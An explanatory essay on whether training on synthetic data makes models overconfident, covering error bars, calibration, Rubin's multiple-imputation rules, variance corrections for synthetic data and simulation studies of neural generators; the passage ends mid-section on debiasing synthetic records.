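# Does training on synthetic data make models overconfident about the real world?

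## Synthetic data and three meanings of overconfidence

Synthetic data is data that a model or simulator produces, rather than data recorded from the world. Statisticians proposed it in the early 1990s as a way to share data without releasing confidential records. An agency fits a statistical model to the records and releases samples from the model instead. AI developers now train models on synthetic data, partly because the supply of good human text may be nearing its limits. The model or procedure that produces the data is the generator, and the model that trains on it is the student. In self-training, the student is a later version of the generator.

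An old worry in statistics is that an analyst who fills the gaps in a dataset with plausible guesses, and then treats them as measurements, will report more certainty than the real measurements support. A language model trained on generated text may have the same problem on a far larger scale. Whether it does depends on what "overconfident" means, and people use the word for at least three different faults.

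### Where synthetic data comes from

To make the oldest kind of synthetic data, an analyst fits a model to a real dataset and draws new records from the model. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) lists several reasons to do this besides privacy. For example, a group of patients may be too small to train a stable predictor, or may contain too few cases of a rare side effect. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi, 2026) counts even the bootstrap, which draws records at random, with replacement, from the sample itself, as a generator of this kind.

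Language models more often learn from the output of another model, usually a stronger one. The developers of the language model A.X K2 generated training data with their own models and stronger open-source ones, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions synthetic text and images, some from Anthropic models that are not on the market.

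*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open language models and roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Four of the six models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. Two existing models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, wrote solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems, which came to about 1.2 trillion tokens. The models that write training data can be smaller than the model trained on it. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-OSS-120B.

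Rewriting keeps the content of a source but changes its form. The K2 Team used GPT-OSS to turn the Qwen3 solutions into study guides (566 billion tokens) and into debates, interviews and tutorials (1.5 trillion tokens), so models wrote both the source and the rewrite. A simulator generates data from rules its programmers wrote. Dale and colleagues mention the reconstruction of MRI scans, where researchers train models on synthetic data that obeys known physics. Simulated data reflects both the programmers' knowledge and their mistakes.

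A generator may also propose solutions for a separate checker to test. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) gives proof checkers, compilers and program tests as examples. For one part of its corpus, the K2 Team wrote prompts with requirements such as a word limit or a compulsory keyword, checked every response with code, and kept only those that met all the requirements. That left 8.6 million documents with 44 billion tokens, a small fraction of the corpus. The team did not check most of the rest. It did not compare the mathematics solutions with reference answers or run the generated programs.

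### Error bars that are too short

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value across repeated samples. Analysts usually cannot repeat their sample, so they calculate the standard error from a formula, which may be wrong for their data. *Assessing the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons*, a simulation study from medical statistics, therefore measures both how much the estimates vary from one repetition to the next and how much variation the method reports. An estimate is overconfident when the reported variation is smaller than the actual variation.

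Coverage measures the same fault for intervals. It is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value, so 95% intervals should have 95% coverage.

Suppose that 45 of 100 people in a survey answer yes. The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 35% to 55%. An analyst then fits the simplest possible generator, which answers yes with 45% probability, and draws 900 more answers from it. With 1,000 records in the formula, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the interval shrinks to about 42–48%. But the analyst hasn't interviewed anyone new, so the estimate is still typically off by about 5 points, and intervals made this way contain the true value less than half the time. The generated data distort only the standard error and the interval. The generated answers split between yes and no as the real ones did,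 apart from random variation, and the best forecast for the next respondent is still a 45% chance of yes.

A generator's answers can also center on the wrong value. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, consider a language model that answers yes with probability 0.50 when the true population share is 0.45. With 100 generated answers, nominal 95% intervals cover the truth 81.4% of the time. With 1,000 answers, coverage falls to 10.9% because the intervals narrow around the wrong number. The generated answers are, if anything, too varied here, since an even split is the most variation a yes-or-no question allows.

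Average coverage can hide a local failure. Hou and Wang give the example of a method with 99% coverage on nine tenths of its tasks and 59% on the remaining tenth, which averages to exactly 95%.

### Missing tails

A generative model learns a distribution, which assigns a probability to every output the model might produce. The rare outputs make up the distribution's tail. If the learned distribution is too narrow, the model gives too much probability to common outputs and too little, or none, to the tail. Narrowing that grows over repeated rounds of training on generated data is one form of model collapse.

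*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of models giving answers that vary too little. When asked for a random number between 1 and 10, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time, where a fair draw would give 10%. Models also answer survey questions about politics and morality with almost no variation, although people disagree about them. The paper separates these failures from what it calls semantic miscalibration, in which a model's confidence does not match the correctness of its claims.

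A small example supports separating the three meanings. Suppose a model solves problems that have ten valid methods, but always uses the same one. It gives each answer 90% confidence, and 90 of 100 answers are right. An examiner who marks those 100 answers reports an accuracy of 90%, give or take 6 points. The model's stated probabilities are well calibrated and the examiner's interval is correct, even though the model lacks the other nine methods.

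### Ninety per cent sure, seventy per cent right

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often its claims turn out to be true. If a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each answer and gets 70 right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Bad luck is very unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 61% to 79%.

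This fault can also occur alone. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which have yes as the true answer. It answers yes 50 times and no 50 times, and 35 of each are right. Its answers split exactly as the true ones do, so no tail is missing, and the examiner's interval for its accuracy is also valid. The only error is the model's stated confidence of 90%, since 70% of its answers are right.

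The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignoring its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of predictions in a group and N is the total number. The example has a single group, and its ECE is 0.20. Adding 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right, lowers the ECE to 0.10. Because the formula uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, an underconfident model that gives 50% confidence and gets 70 of 100 right also scores 0.20. A rise in ECE is therefore not evidence of overconfidence unless confidence is also shown to exceed accuracy.

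Temperature is a single number that scales all of a model's confidences. For a yes-or-no answer, it divides the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of being right to the probability of being wrong. The log-odds are 2.20 at 90% confidence and 0.85 at 70%, so a temperature of about 2.6 turns every 90% in the example into 70%. This reduces the ECE to zero but doesn't change the answers, so 30 of them are still wrong.

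The new temperature also doesn't help anyone find those 30 wrong answers. That depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is commonly measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in the example scores 0.5 at any temperature because it gives all its answers the same confidence. A second model might give its 70 right answers 96% confidence and its 30 wrong ones 76%, which again averages 90%. Its AUROC is 1, yet its ECE, taken over the two groups, is about 0.26, worse than the first model's original 0.20. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* lists calibration and discrimination as separate measures of a prediction method.

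A language model's confidence can also be defined in different ways. Researchers read it from the token probabilities, ask the model to state a figure, or sample many answers and count how often they agree. These measures can conflict. Hu and colleagues describe models that were told a coin lands on heads with probability 0.7. The models correctly reported 0.7 when asked, but the probabilities from which they sampled did not match it. Hu and colleagues also cite a study of short factual questions in which every model tested stated a confidence higher than its accuracy.

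### The argument

The worry about synthetic data can now take the form of an argument:

1. A generated example carries no information about the world beyond what the generator had, plus whatever an outside check adds.
2. Training counts the example as an observation.
3. A learner that counts more observations than it has becomes surer than its evidence allows.
4. Its confidence about the world therefore exceeds its accuracy.

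Premise 1 concerns error bars, because the information in a dataset limits how short a valid error bar can be. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which expresses how precisely a dataset can pin down an unknown quantity. Dale and colleagues prove that if a generator depends only on a real sample, the real and generated data together hold exactly as much Fisher information as the real sample alone. The probability of seeing both datasets is the probability of the real data times the probability of the generated data given the real data. Only the first factor depends on the unknown quantity, because the generator had no access to it except through the real data, so the generated records cannot help to locate it. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares the procedure to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no resolution. According to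 that paper, augmentation with generated data can still improve an estimate, but by smoothing it rather than by adding information.

The premise is weaker than it may sound. Dale and colleagues also show that someone who receives the generated data without the original sample can learn from it, up to the amount that the sample held. A student can thus learn a great deal from a teacher that has read more. The clause about outside checks comes from a similar result about mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, what a student can know about its task has as its ceiling the information in the data plus the information that a check adds to it:

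I(task; data, check) = I(task; data) + I(task; check | data)

If a model trains on its own output and nothing outside the loop intervenes, the last term is zero.

The K2 Team almost states premise 2 outright. It treats a document as a dataset in which "every token is a label for the context before it". The team keeps generated solutions with wrong answers because, on this view, each contains thousands of good labels and only a few bad ones. In a survey, counting generated answers as observations raises the sample size in the formula, which narrows the error bar. In a language model, it pulls the learned distribution towards whatever the generator produces often, so premise 2 is also relevant to missing tails. If the generator seldom gives the true answer, the student may become highly confident in a common but false one.

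Premise 3 is also about error bars, as in the survey with 900 invented respondents. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) starts from a similar case, in which a researcher has few human answers to a new question and adds a language model's answers as if people had given them. The resulting interval is narrow and may miss the population's true share. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) warns that the same practice inflates the false positive rate in hypothesis tests. Multiple imputation, a long-standing statistical remedy for invented values, fills in the unknowns several times and, under Rubin's rules, adds the disagreement between the versions to the error bar.

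Premise 4, which is also the conclusion, is about stated probabilities. A language model outputs a probability for each next token, or a figure such as "90% sure" when someone asks for one, but no standard error. Being sure therefore means having short error bars in premise 3 and high confidence in particular answers in premise 4, and the step from one to the other needs separate evidence. In the survey, the 900 generated answers cut the error bar to about a third of its length but left the forecast for the next respondent at 45%.

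## Multiple imputation and Rubin's rules for combining generated datasets

Survey statisticians met the problem in premise 3 long before anyone trained a language model. People leave questions blank, and most statistical software expects a full table, so somebody has to fill in the missing values, which is called imputation. Often, someone else analyses the result. *Multiple Imputation After 18+ Years* (Rubin, 1996) describes the intended case as a public database built by one party and analysed by others, who have standard software and know little about why values are missing.

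### Filling the gaps once

Suppose an agency asks 400 people for their test scores, which have a standard deviation of 10. If everyone answered, the average score would have a variance of 10²/400 = 0.25 and a standard error of √0.25 = 0.50. But only 200 people answer, and they do not differ systematically from the rest, so the standard error of their average is 10/√200, or about 0.71. Filling the gaps with values derived from the same 200 answers can't make the average more precise.

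The crudest method fills every gap with the average of the 200 answers. The overall average doesn't change, so its actual standard error is still 0.71. But half the values in the table are now identical, which lowers the standard deviation to about 7.1. The software uses this lower figure and counts all 400 records, so it reports a standard error of 0.35, half the correct value.

Filling gaps with predictions also distorts relationships between variables. Näf (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation*, simulated 5,000 pairs of values, deleted about half the values of one variable and replaced them with predictions from a regression. The replacements all lay on a straight line, and the slope estimated in a later analysis was about 1.5, when the true slope was 1. Drawing each replacement at random from the distribution around its prediction brought the estimate to about 1.03.

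Random draws restore the spread of the data, but the software still counts the filled-in values as real answers. If the agency fills the 200 gaps this way, the software reports a standard error of 0.50, as if the survey were complete. The actual standard error is between 0.79 and 0.87, depending on how the agency makes the draws. It is higher than 0.71 because the draws add noise. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true average less than 80% of the time, and the analyst can't discover this from the table. The missing part of the variance is the amount by which the estimate would have changed with a different set of draws. Pan, Wei and He of the US National Center for Health Statistics note that only multiple imputation can capture it.

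### Rubin's rule for missing values

Donald Rubin set out the remedy in a 1987 book, *Multiple Imputation for Nonresponse in Surveys*. It has five steps:

1. Fit a model to the observed values, draw a full set of missing values from it, and repeat until there are m completed datasets.
2. Analyse each dataset as if it were complete, which gives m estimates, each with its own variance.
3. Average the m estimates. This is the final estimate.
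4. Average the m variances to get Ū, the within-dataset variance, and calculate how much the m estimates vary around their average to get B, the between-dataset variance.
5. Combine the two:

T = Ū + (1 + 1/m)B

The square root of T is the standard error. In the survey, five completed datasets might give averages of 49.4, 50.6, 50.1, 49.6 and 50.3. Their mean is 50.0 and their variance, B, is 0.245. Each dataset has 400 records with a standard deviation of about 10, so Ū is 0.25. Then

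T = 0.25 + 1.2 × 0.245 = 0.544

and the standard error is 0.74 instead of 0.50. Five datasets give only a rough idea of B, so Rubin used a t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal curve, to turn the standard error into an interval. Here the 95% interval runs from 48.4 to 51.6. Naive analysis of a single dataset with an average of 50.0 would give 49.0 to 51.0.

Ū is the variance the estimate would have had if everyone had answered. B is the variance added by the missing answers, and the extra B/m accounts for the random variation that remains after averaging only m datasets. With more datasets, the standard error in this example would settle near 0.71, the standard error for 200 real answers.

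Premise 3 therefore describes an avoidable fault in how people analyse generated values. Users of a multiply imputed survey can avoid it without knowing which values the agency filled in, provided they have several versions of those values and the differences between versions correctly reflect the uncertainty about the missing data.

### Generating every record

In 1993, Rubin proposed extending imputation to every record to create synthetic public data. The agency releasing the data treats everyone outside its sample as missing, fills in the whole population several times, and publishes a random sample from each version. *Practical data synthesis for large samples* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2014) shows that the agency can instead draw each published dataset directly from its fitted model, without filling in the population first.

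Rubin's 1987 rule does not suit such data. The rule that does, as Reiter (2003), in *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets*, explains, comes from work by Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin in the same year. It subtracts the within-dataset variance:

T = (1 + 1/m)B − Ū

B now contains two kinds of variation, which is why the formula has a minus sign even though noisier datasets should mean longer error bars. Suppose the agency has all 400 real answers and publishes five datasets of 400 generated records. The average of the real answers differs from the true population average with variance U = 0.25. For each dataset, the agency first uses the real data to draw a plausible value for the population average, and these values also vary with variance U. It then draws 400 records around that value, and their average differs from it with a further variance, V, also 0.25. The five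 published averages therefore vary with variance U + V, so B is about 0.50.

Only U reflects uncertainty about the population. V is noise from drawing a limited number of records, and Ū estimates V, so subtracting Ū from B leaves an estimate of U. Raab and colleagues derive the true variance of the combined estimate as

U + (U + V)/m

which is 0.25 + 0.50/5 = 0.35 here. Putting B − Ū in place of U, and B in place of U + V, turns this expression into the rule, and 1.2 × 0.50 − 0.25 is again 0.35.

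Statisticians have disagreed about why the formula has a minus sign. Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin attributed it to sampling from each imaginary population. Raab and colleagues agree that this sampling adds V to B, but they don't think it is the underlying reason. They argue that the analyst subtracts to recover U, which belongs to confidential data the analyst can't see, so an analyst who could estimate U another way would not need to subtract anything.

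Because of the subtraction, the rule also works for datasets of any size. If the agency publishes 10,000 records in each dataset, still generated from a model fitted to 400 real answers, V falls to 0.01 and B to 0.26. The rule then gives T = 0.302 and a standard error of 0.55. Naive analysis of one of these datasets would give a standard error of 0.10.

### Replacing only some values

Many agencies replace only the sensitive values. Reiter mentions the US Federal Reserve Board, which replaced monetary values that carried a high risk of disclosure in its Survey of Consumer Finances and left the rest alone. For such partly synthetic data the rule is

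T = Ū + B/m

Here the agency had every real value when it fitted the model, so it lost no information and Ū already estimates the variance of the real-data estimate. The analyst adds only B/m, to account for the noise from a limited number of draws. In a survey with missing answers, the analyst also adds B, because nobody saw the missing values.

Reiter tested the rules on samples of 100 values with a standard deviation of 10, so the average of the real data had a variance of 1.00. In one version of the test, Reiter replaced 20 randomly chosen values in each of five datasets and repeated this 5,000 times. The combined estimate had an actual variance of 1.10. The partly synthetic rule gave 1.07 on average, and the 1987 rule gave 1.42. The fully synthetic rule gave a negative variance in all 5,000 runs. The between-dataset variance B was only about 0.35 because just 20 values were replaced,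 so subtracting the average within-dataset variance Ū, which was about 1, made the result negative.

*Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R Package NPBayesImputeCat* (Hu, Akande and Wang, 2020) sets out all three rules side by side. The rules use the same Ū and B, so an analyst needs to know how the agency made the data to choose between them.

### Proper imputation

In the fully synthetic example, the agency drew a new plausible population average before generating each dataset. Without this step, all five datasets would come from one fixed model and differ too little from each other. Rubin called imputation "proper" when its draws reflect uncertainty about the imputing model as well as the randomness of individual values.

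Murray (2018), in *Multiple Imputation*, reduces the formal definition to three main conditions. Over a very large number of completed datasets, the average estimate and the average variance should each be close to what complete data would give. B should match how much the averaged estimate would vary if a different set of people had responded. Many sensible-looking methods fail the condition on B, including the obvious one of finding the best-fitting parameters and drawing values from the fitted model.

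In the half-answered survey, this method gives a B of about 0.125 instead of 0.25. Rubin's 1987 rule then gives T = 0.40 and a standard error of 0.63, below the 0.71 justified by the 200 answers. The understatement is moderate because Ū still makes up most of T.

The problem is much worse with fully synthetic data. The table compares a generator that redraws its parameters for each dataset with one that keeps its best fit. Each generates five datasets of 400 records, and Ū, the average within-dataset variance, is 0.25 in both cases.

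| Generator | B | Fully synthetic rule, (1 + 1/m)B − Ū | Partly synthetic rule, Ū + B/m | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraws its parameters | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Keeps one fixed fit | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the fixed generator, B contains only V. The fully synthetic rule subtracts V and leaves almost nothing, so the standard error comes out at 0.22 when it should be 0.55. Extra datasets make this worse because T equals 0.25/m on average. With 100 datasets, the estimated standard error would be 0.05, while the actual standard error would stay near 0.50. Each new dataset makes the estimate of the generator's best guess more precise, and the analyst mistakes this for knowledge of the population.

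Proper draws take more work. A Bayesian imputer calculates a probability distribution over the model's parameters. For each dataset, it draws one set of parameters from that distribution and uses them to draw the values. The approximate Bayesian bootstrap is a shortcut that generates each dataset from a new bootstrap resample of the real records, so variation between the resamples approximates uncertainty about the parameters.

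In *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Räisä, Jälkö and colleagues (2022) conclude that a generator that uses a single best estimate of its parameters is unsuitable for Rubin's rules. Raab and colleagues recommend such a generator in many cases, because redrawing the parameters adds noise and raises the true variance from 0.30 to 0.35. The table shows how both can be right. Räisä and colleagues are considering the fully synthetic rule, where B is the only source of information about U. Raab and colleagues estimate U from Ū, which works with a fixed generator as long as the analyst would treat the real and synthetic data in the same way.

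That condition can fail, for example when an agency interviews people in clusters, such as whole neighbourhoods, but publishes synthetic records as a simple random sample. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the real data hold less information than the same number of independent answers, and Ū is smaller than U. The analyst then needs several datasets, each generated from redrawn parameters. Differential privacy, which adds deliberate noise to protect individuals, causes a similar difficulty, so Räisä and colleagues build a generator whose parameter draws also reflect the privacy noise.

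### One hundred real values and nine hundred generated ones

People who train models on synthetic data usually have one generated dataset, and they often mix it with real data. The closest statistical case is like the earlier survey with 900 generated answers, but it uses measured values instead of yes-or-no answers. An analyst has 100 real values with a standard deviation of 10, fits a normal distribution to them, draws 900 more values from the fit, and averages all 1,000.

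The formula for 1,000 observations gives a standard error of 10/√1,000, or 0.32. But the 900 values scatter around the real sample's average, not around the population's. If the real average is 1.5 too high, the generated values will be about 1.5 too high as well. The combined average inherits the full variance of the real one, 10²/100 = 1.00. To this it adds the noise in the generated values, whose average has variance 10²/900 and carries a weight of 0.9:

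1.00 + 0.9² × 10²/900 = 1.09

The true standard error is the square root, about 1.04. The naive 95% interval extends 0.62 either side of the estimate when it should extend about 2.05, and it contains the population average about 45% of the time. Other amounts of generated data give the following results:

| Real values | Generated values | Naive standard error | True standard error | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
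|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.71 | 1.12 | 78% |
| 100 | 900 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 45% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 15% |

Adding generated data makes the estimate only slightly less precise. The loss is largest, at 12% relative to the average of the real data alone, when there are equal amounts of real and generated data. As more generated data are added, their noise averages out and the combined estimate approaches the average of the 100 real values, but coverage keeps falling. A check on the estimate's accuracy would therefore show little wrong with the largest dataset, even though its error bar is the most misleading.

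Rubin's rules can't help here, since one dataset gives no B. Raab and colleagues found a correction that needs only one, for an analyst who receives the synthetic data without the real data. In this formula m is the number of synthetic records, not the number of datasets, and n is the number of real records behind them:

corrected standard error = naive standard error × √(1 + m/n)

In the correction factor √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of synthetic records and n the number of real ones, the 1 accounts for noise in the synthetic records. The m/n term accounts for the variance from the real sample, which is nine times as large when 900 records are generated from 100. The naive standard error from the 900 generated values alone is 0.33, and multiplying it by √10 gives the correct value of 1.05. This factor applies when the generator's parameters are fitted once and held fixed. If the generator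 redraws its parameters before producing the data, the factor is √(1 + 2m/n) and the standard error rises to 1.45. For the mixture of 100 real and 900 generated values, the factor is √(1 + m/n + m/(n + m)), or 3.30, which raises the standard error from 0.32 to 1.04.

The size of the correction depends on how much real data the generator was trained on. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2023) compares two generators that each produce 200 synthetic records. The formula lengthens the error bar by 73% if the generator was trained on 100 real observations, but by only 0.1% if it was trained on 100,000. Naive analysis is therefore nearly right when the generator is trained on far more real records than it produces synthetic ones, provided that its model is correct.

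Decruyenaere and colleagues call the formula a minimal correction. Their proof requires an estimate whose error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the data halves the error. Deep-learning generators don't guarantee such an estimate, because developers constrain them to prevent them from memorising their training data, and this introduces errors that may shrink more slowly. If they do, the factor √(1 + m/n) leaves the error bar too short.

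### Uncongenial models, negative variances and shared errors

An imputer and an analyst who work separately will often make different assumptions. Meng (1994), in *Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input*, introduced the term "uncongenial" to describe this mismatch. Roughly, an analysis is congenial to the imputations if a single Bayesian model could have produced both. Bartlett and Hughes (2019), in *Bootstrap Inference for Multiple Imputation under Uncongeniality and Misspecification*, note that congenial imputation is also proper for the analysis, and that without congeniality Rubin's variance estimate can be too large or too small.

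The error bar can be too short when the imputer leaves out something the analyst wants to study. Suppose a drug works better in women than in men, but the imputer's model assumes the same effect for everybody. Imputed men and women then respond alike, so an analyst who compares the sexes will underestimate the difference, possibly with too much confidence. The error bar can be too long when the imputer uses good information that the analyst's model leaves out, because the imputations are then more precise than the analyst's formulas allow for. Meng saw this as a point in favour of multiple imputation, because the imputer often knows things about the survey that its users don't, and users who handle missing answers themselves tend to rely on convenient but unrealistic assumptions.

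Statisticians usually tolerate long error bars more readily than short ones. *Why and when multiple imputation works*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook, asks only that intervals reach at least their stated coverage. Under that standard the practical advice is to make the imputer's model richer than the analyst's. Xie and Meng (2017), in *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective*, studied when this is safe. In Murray's summary, Rubin's rule generally remains valid with a richer imputation model, if the analyst's method makes good use of the data, but there is no such guarantee with a poorer one. Xie and Meng also offer a cautious replacement for the rule, which adds the within and between standard errors before squaring them:

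T = (√Ū + √B)² + B/m

In the half-answered survey, this protection raises the standard error from 0.74 to 1.02. The original figure was correct, so the new one is about 38% too large.

*Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching* (Yu, D'Agostino McGowan and Williamson, 2026) reports that coverage under Rubin's rules was as much as 23 percentage points below the nominal 95% in some simulations and above 95% in others. It also cites a study of HIV patients in which Rubin's standard error was too large, and the Robins–Wang method gave one about 29% smaller. That method calculates how errors in the fitted imputation model carry over into the final estimate, so it doesn't rely on disagreement between datasets. However, it requires details of both the imputation model and the analysis model, which a separate analyst may not have.

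Another remedy is to resample the real data, impute and analyse each resample, and see how much the results vary. Bartlett and Hughes find that this gives valid variances for uncongenial models, while imputing first and then resampling the completed data generally does not. The second procedure never refits the imputation model to a different set of real observations, so the variation in the results doesn't reflect that model's uncertainty. Näf recommends resampling first for modern imputation methods based on decision trees, because Rubin's rules tend to give them error bars that are too short, but warns that little theory supports using it with these methods.

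The fully synthetic rule can also give a negative variance, even with properly generated datasets, because it subtracts one estimate from another. In the example with B near 0.50 and Ū = 0.25, this happens about 20% of the time with five datasets and about 3% of the time with 20. *Fully Synthetic Data for Complex Surveys* (2023) develops a related rule that can also go negative, and in that case substitutes a multiple of the average within-dataset variance, a fix the paper describes as ad hoc. Raab and colleagues found their own formulas many times more precise than the subtraction rule.

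None of these formulas corrects an estimate that centers on the wrong value. B measures how much the estimates differ between datasets, and datasets from the same faulty model share its faults. Five datasets from Hou and Wang's biased language model, for example, would all give roughly the same wrong share. In a similar case from Reiter's simulations, the procedure replaced only values above 10 but drew the replacements from the whole sample. The average came out 2.4 too low, and intervals from the partly synthetic rule covered the truth 21% of the time. The Robins–Wang method doesn't solve this either, because it corrects the variance but not the estimate.

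Murray quotes Reiter's remark that very low coverage in practice comes more often from biased imputations than from a faulty variance formula, and reports similar experience. Larger samples make this problem worse because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same. The parameter draws also concentrate on the best-fitting version of the wrong model, so the imputed datasets agree more closely.

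Raab and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the real data came from the model the generator uses, but they consider this "highly unlikely to be exactly true" and treat every conclusion from synthetic data as approximate. In the UK Longitudinal Studies, for which they developed their methods, researchers use synthetic records to explore the data and write their code, and staff then run the final analysis on the real records. The US Census Bureau has a similar policy for its synthetic data and strongly discourages researchers from publishing results based on synthetic data alone.

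## What happens to error bars when generated data is analysed as real

Many generators are now neural networks, and the correction formulas may leave error bars too short for data from these generators. Researchers can measure how short by starting from a population whose true values they know. They train a generator on a sample from it, analyse the output as if it were real, and calculate a 95% interval. They repeat this many times and count how often the interval contains the true value.

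### Simulated patients

Decruyenaere and colleagues invented a population of patients with five variables: age, disease stage, a biomarker, whether they received a therapy and whether they died. They drew 200 samples at each of five sizes, from 50 to 5,000 patients, then trained every generator on each sample and used it to generate a synthetic dataset of the same size. When the real and synthetic datasets are the same size, the single-dataset correction multiplies the naive standard error by √2, so an uncorrected error bar should be about 29% too short.

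Synthpop, a classical generator, builds each record one variable at a time, using standard regressions on the variables already filled in. At 5,000 patients, the naive standard error for average age was 27% too small, close to what theory predicts. CTGAN uses two neural networks, one that generates records and one that learns to tell them from real ones. Its naive standard error was 46% too small at 50 patients and 79% too small at 5,000, where the estimates varied almost five times as much as the formula implied.

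Error bars that are too short produce false discoveries. The team tested the hypothesis that average age equals its true value, which a sound test should reject only 5% of the time. Naive analysis rejected it more often with every kind of generator. The correction lowered the rate to about 5% for the classical generators, though it also made real differences harder to detect. It did not bring the rate down to 5% for CTGAN or TVAE, a neural network that compresses records and then reconstructs them.

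Some estimates also centered on the wrong value. In CTGAN's data, estimates of the effect of age on death were about 97% too small on average, at both 50 and 5,000 patients. At 5,000 patients the error bar was almost exactly the right length, but it surrounded a value near zero. Classical generators can fail in the same way when their model is wrong, and one that sorted ages into bins shrank the effect by 58%. The team had tuned CTGAN on how well it matched each variable's distribution separately, which doesn't measure whether relationships between variables are preserved.

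### Census records

In a case study, the team treated 45,222 people in the Adult Census Income dataset as the whole population. They drew samples of 5,000 and generated 5,000 synthetic people from each, once with Synthpop and once with CTGAN on its default settings. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Data | Naive coverage | Corrected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | Real | 95.5% | – |
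| Average age | Synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% |
| Average age | CTGAN | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| Effect of age on income | Real | 98.0% | – |
| Effect of age on income | Synthpop | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| Effect of age on income | CTGAN | 59.4% | 77.2% |

For average age, Synthpop's coverage almost exactly matched the theory's predictions of 83% without the correction and 95% with it. The correction fell short for the effect of age on income, where the team had used decision trees for some variables. The formula doesn't allow for the errors of such flexible models.

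Across all the repetitions, the mean ages estimated from CTGAN's data were on average only 1.6% too low. But individual estimates were spread about 16 times as widely as the naive standard error implied, and the correction lengthened the error bar by only 41%.

### Why the correction fails for neural generators

The correction accounts for sampling error in both the real and synthetic records. It assumes that the generator otherwise reproduces the real sample's estimate, as a well-chosen classical model does.

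A neural generator usually doesn't, because of regularisation, the constraints that stop it from memorising its training data. Developers choose these constraints to give a good overall fit, so a particular quantity, such as average age, may come out wrong. This error, called regularisation bias, can point in a different direction each time someone trains a generator, which would explain why CTGAN's ages were nearly right on average but usually wrong in any one dataset.

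Suppose that ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, and that an analyst has 5,000 synthetic records from a generator trained on 5,000 real ones. The naive standard error is 0.14 years and the corrected one is 0.20. If the generator's average age typically misses the real sample's by 2 years, the actual standard error is

√(0.20² + 2²) ≈ 2.01

The correction then raises coverage only from 11% to about 15%. Generating a million records would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the generator's average.

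More real data also reduces error less than the formula implies. An ordinary standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but Decruyenaere and colleagues estimated that CTGAN's error shrank in proportion to 1/n^0.40 for average age and 1/n^0.19 for the share of patients receiving therapy. At those rates, a hundredfold increase in data divides the errors by about 6.3 and 2.4, while the formula divides the error bar by ten. The error bar thus understates the error more as the sample grows. The team advises anyone who wants valid intervals to use a classical generator with a prespecified model.

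Not all flexible generators fail, however. El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*, took repeated samples from three health datasets and generated up to 20 synthetic datasets from each sample. One generator used a sequence of boosted decision trees. Analysing a single one of its datasets as if it were real gave the wrong coverage, but combining the results from at least ten, using rules designed for synthetic data, brought coverage to the nominal level. CTGAN, another of the generators, did considerably worse.

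El Emam and colleagues also found that generating more records than the real sample contained artificially raised statistical power if the analyst didn't apply the combining rules. *Dimensionality-modulated generative AI for safe biomedical dataset augmentation* gives an example from a test dataset with two classes. One variable differed by chance between the classes in the original data, and the difference became more significant as the researchers generated more records.

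### Repairing the data for a chosen estimate

If the generator's average is wrong, whoever holds the real data can correct it. *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024) proposes generating a very large sample, perhaps a million records, to find the generator's average. If the generator's average age is 48 and the real sample's is 50, the data holder adds 2 years to every synthetic age. The analyst then applies the usual correction for a single dataset.

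For the effect of a therapy on blood pressure, the data holder first calculates b, the amount by which the generator's version of the effect falls short. Each synthetic blood pressure then becomes

blood pressure + b × (therapy − expected therapy)

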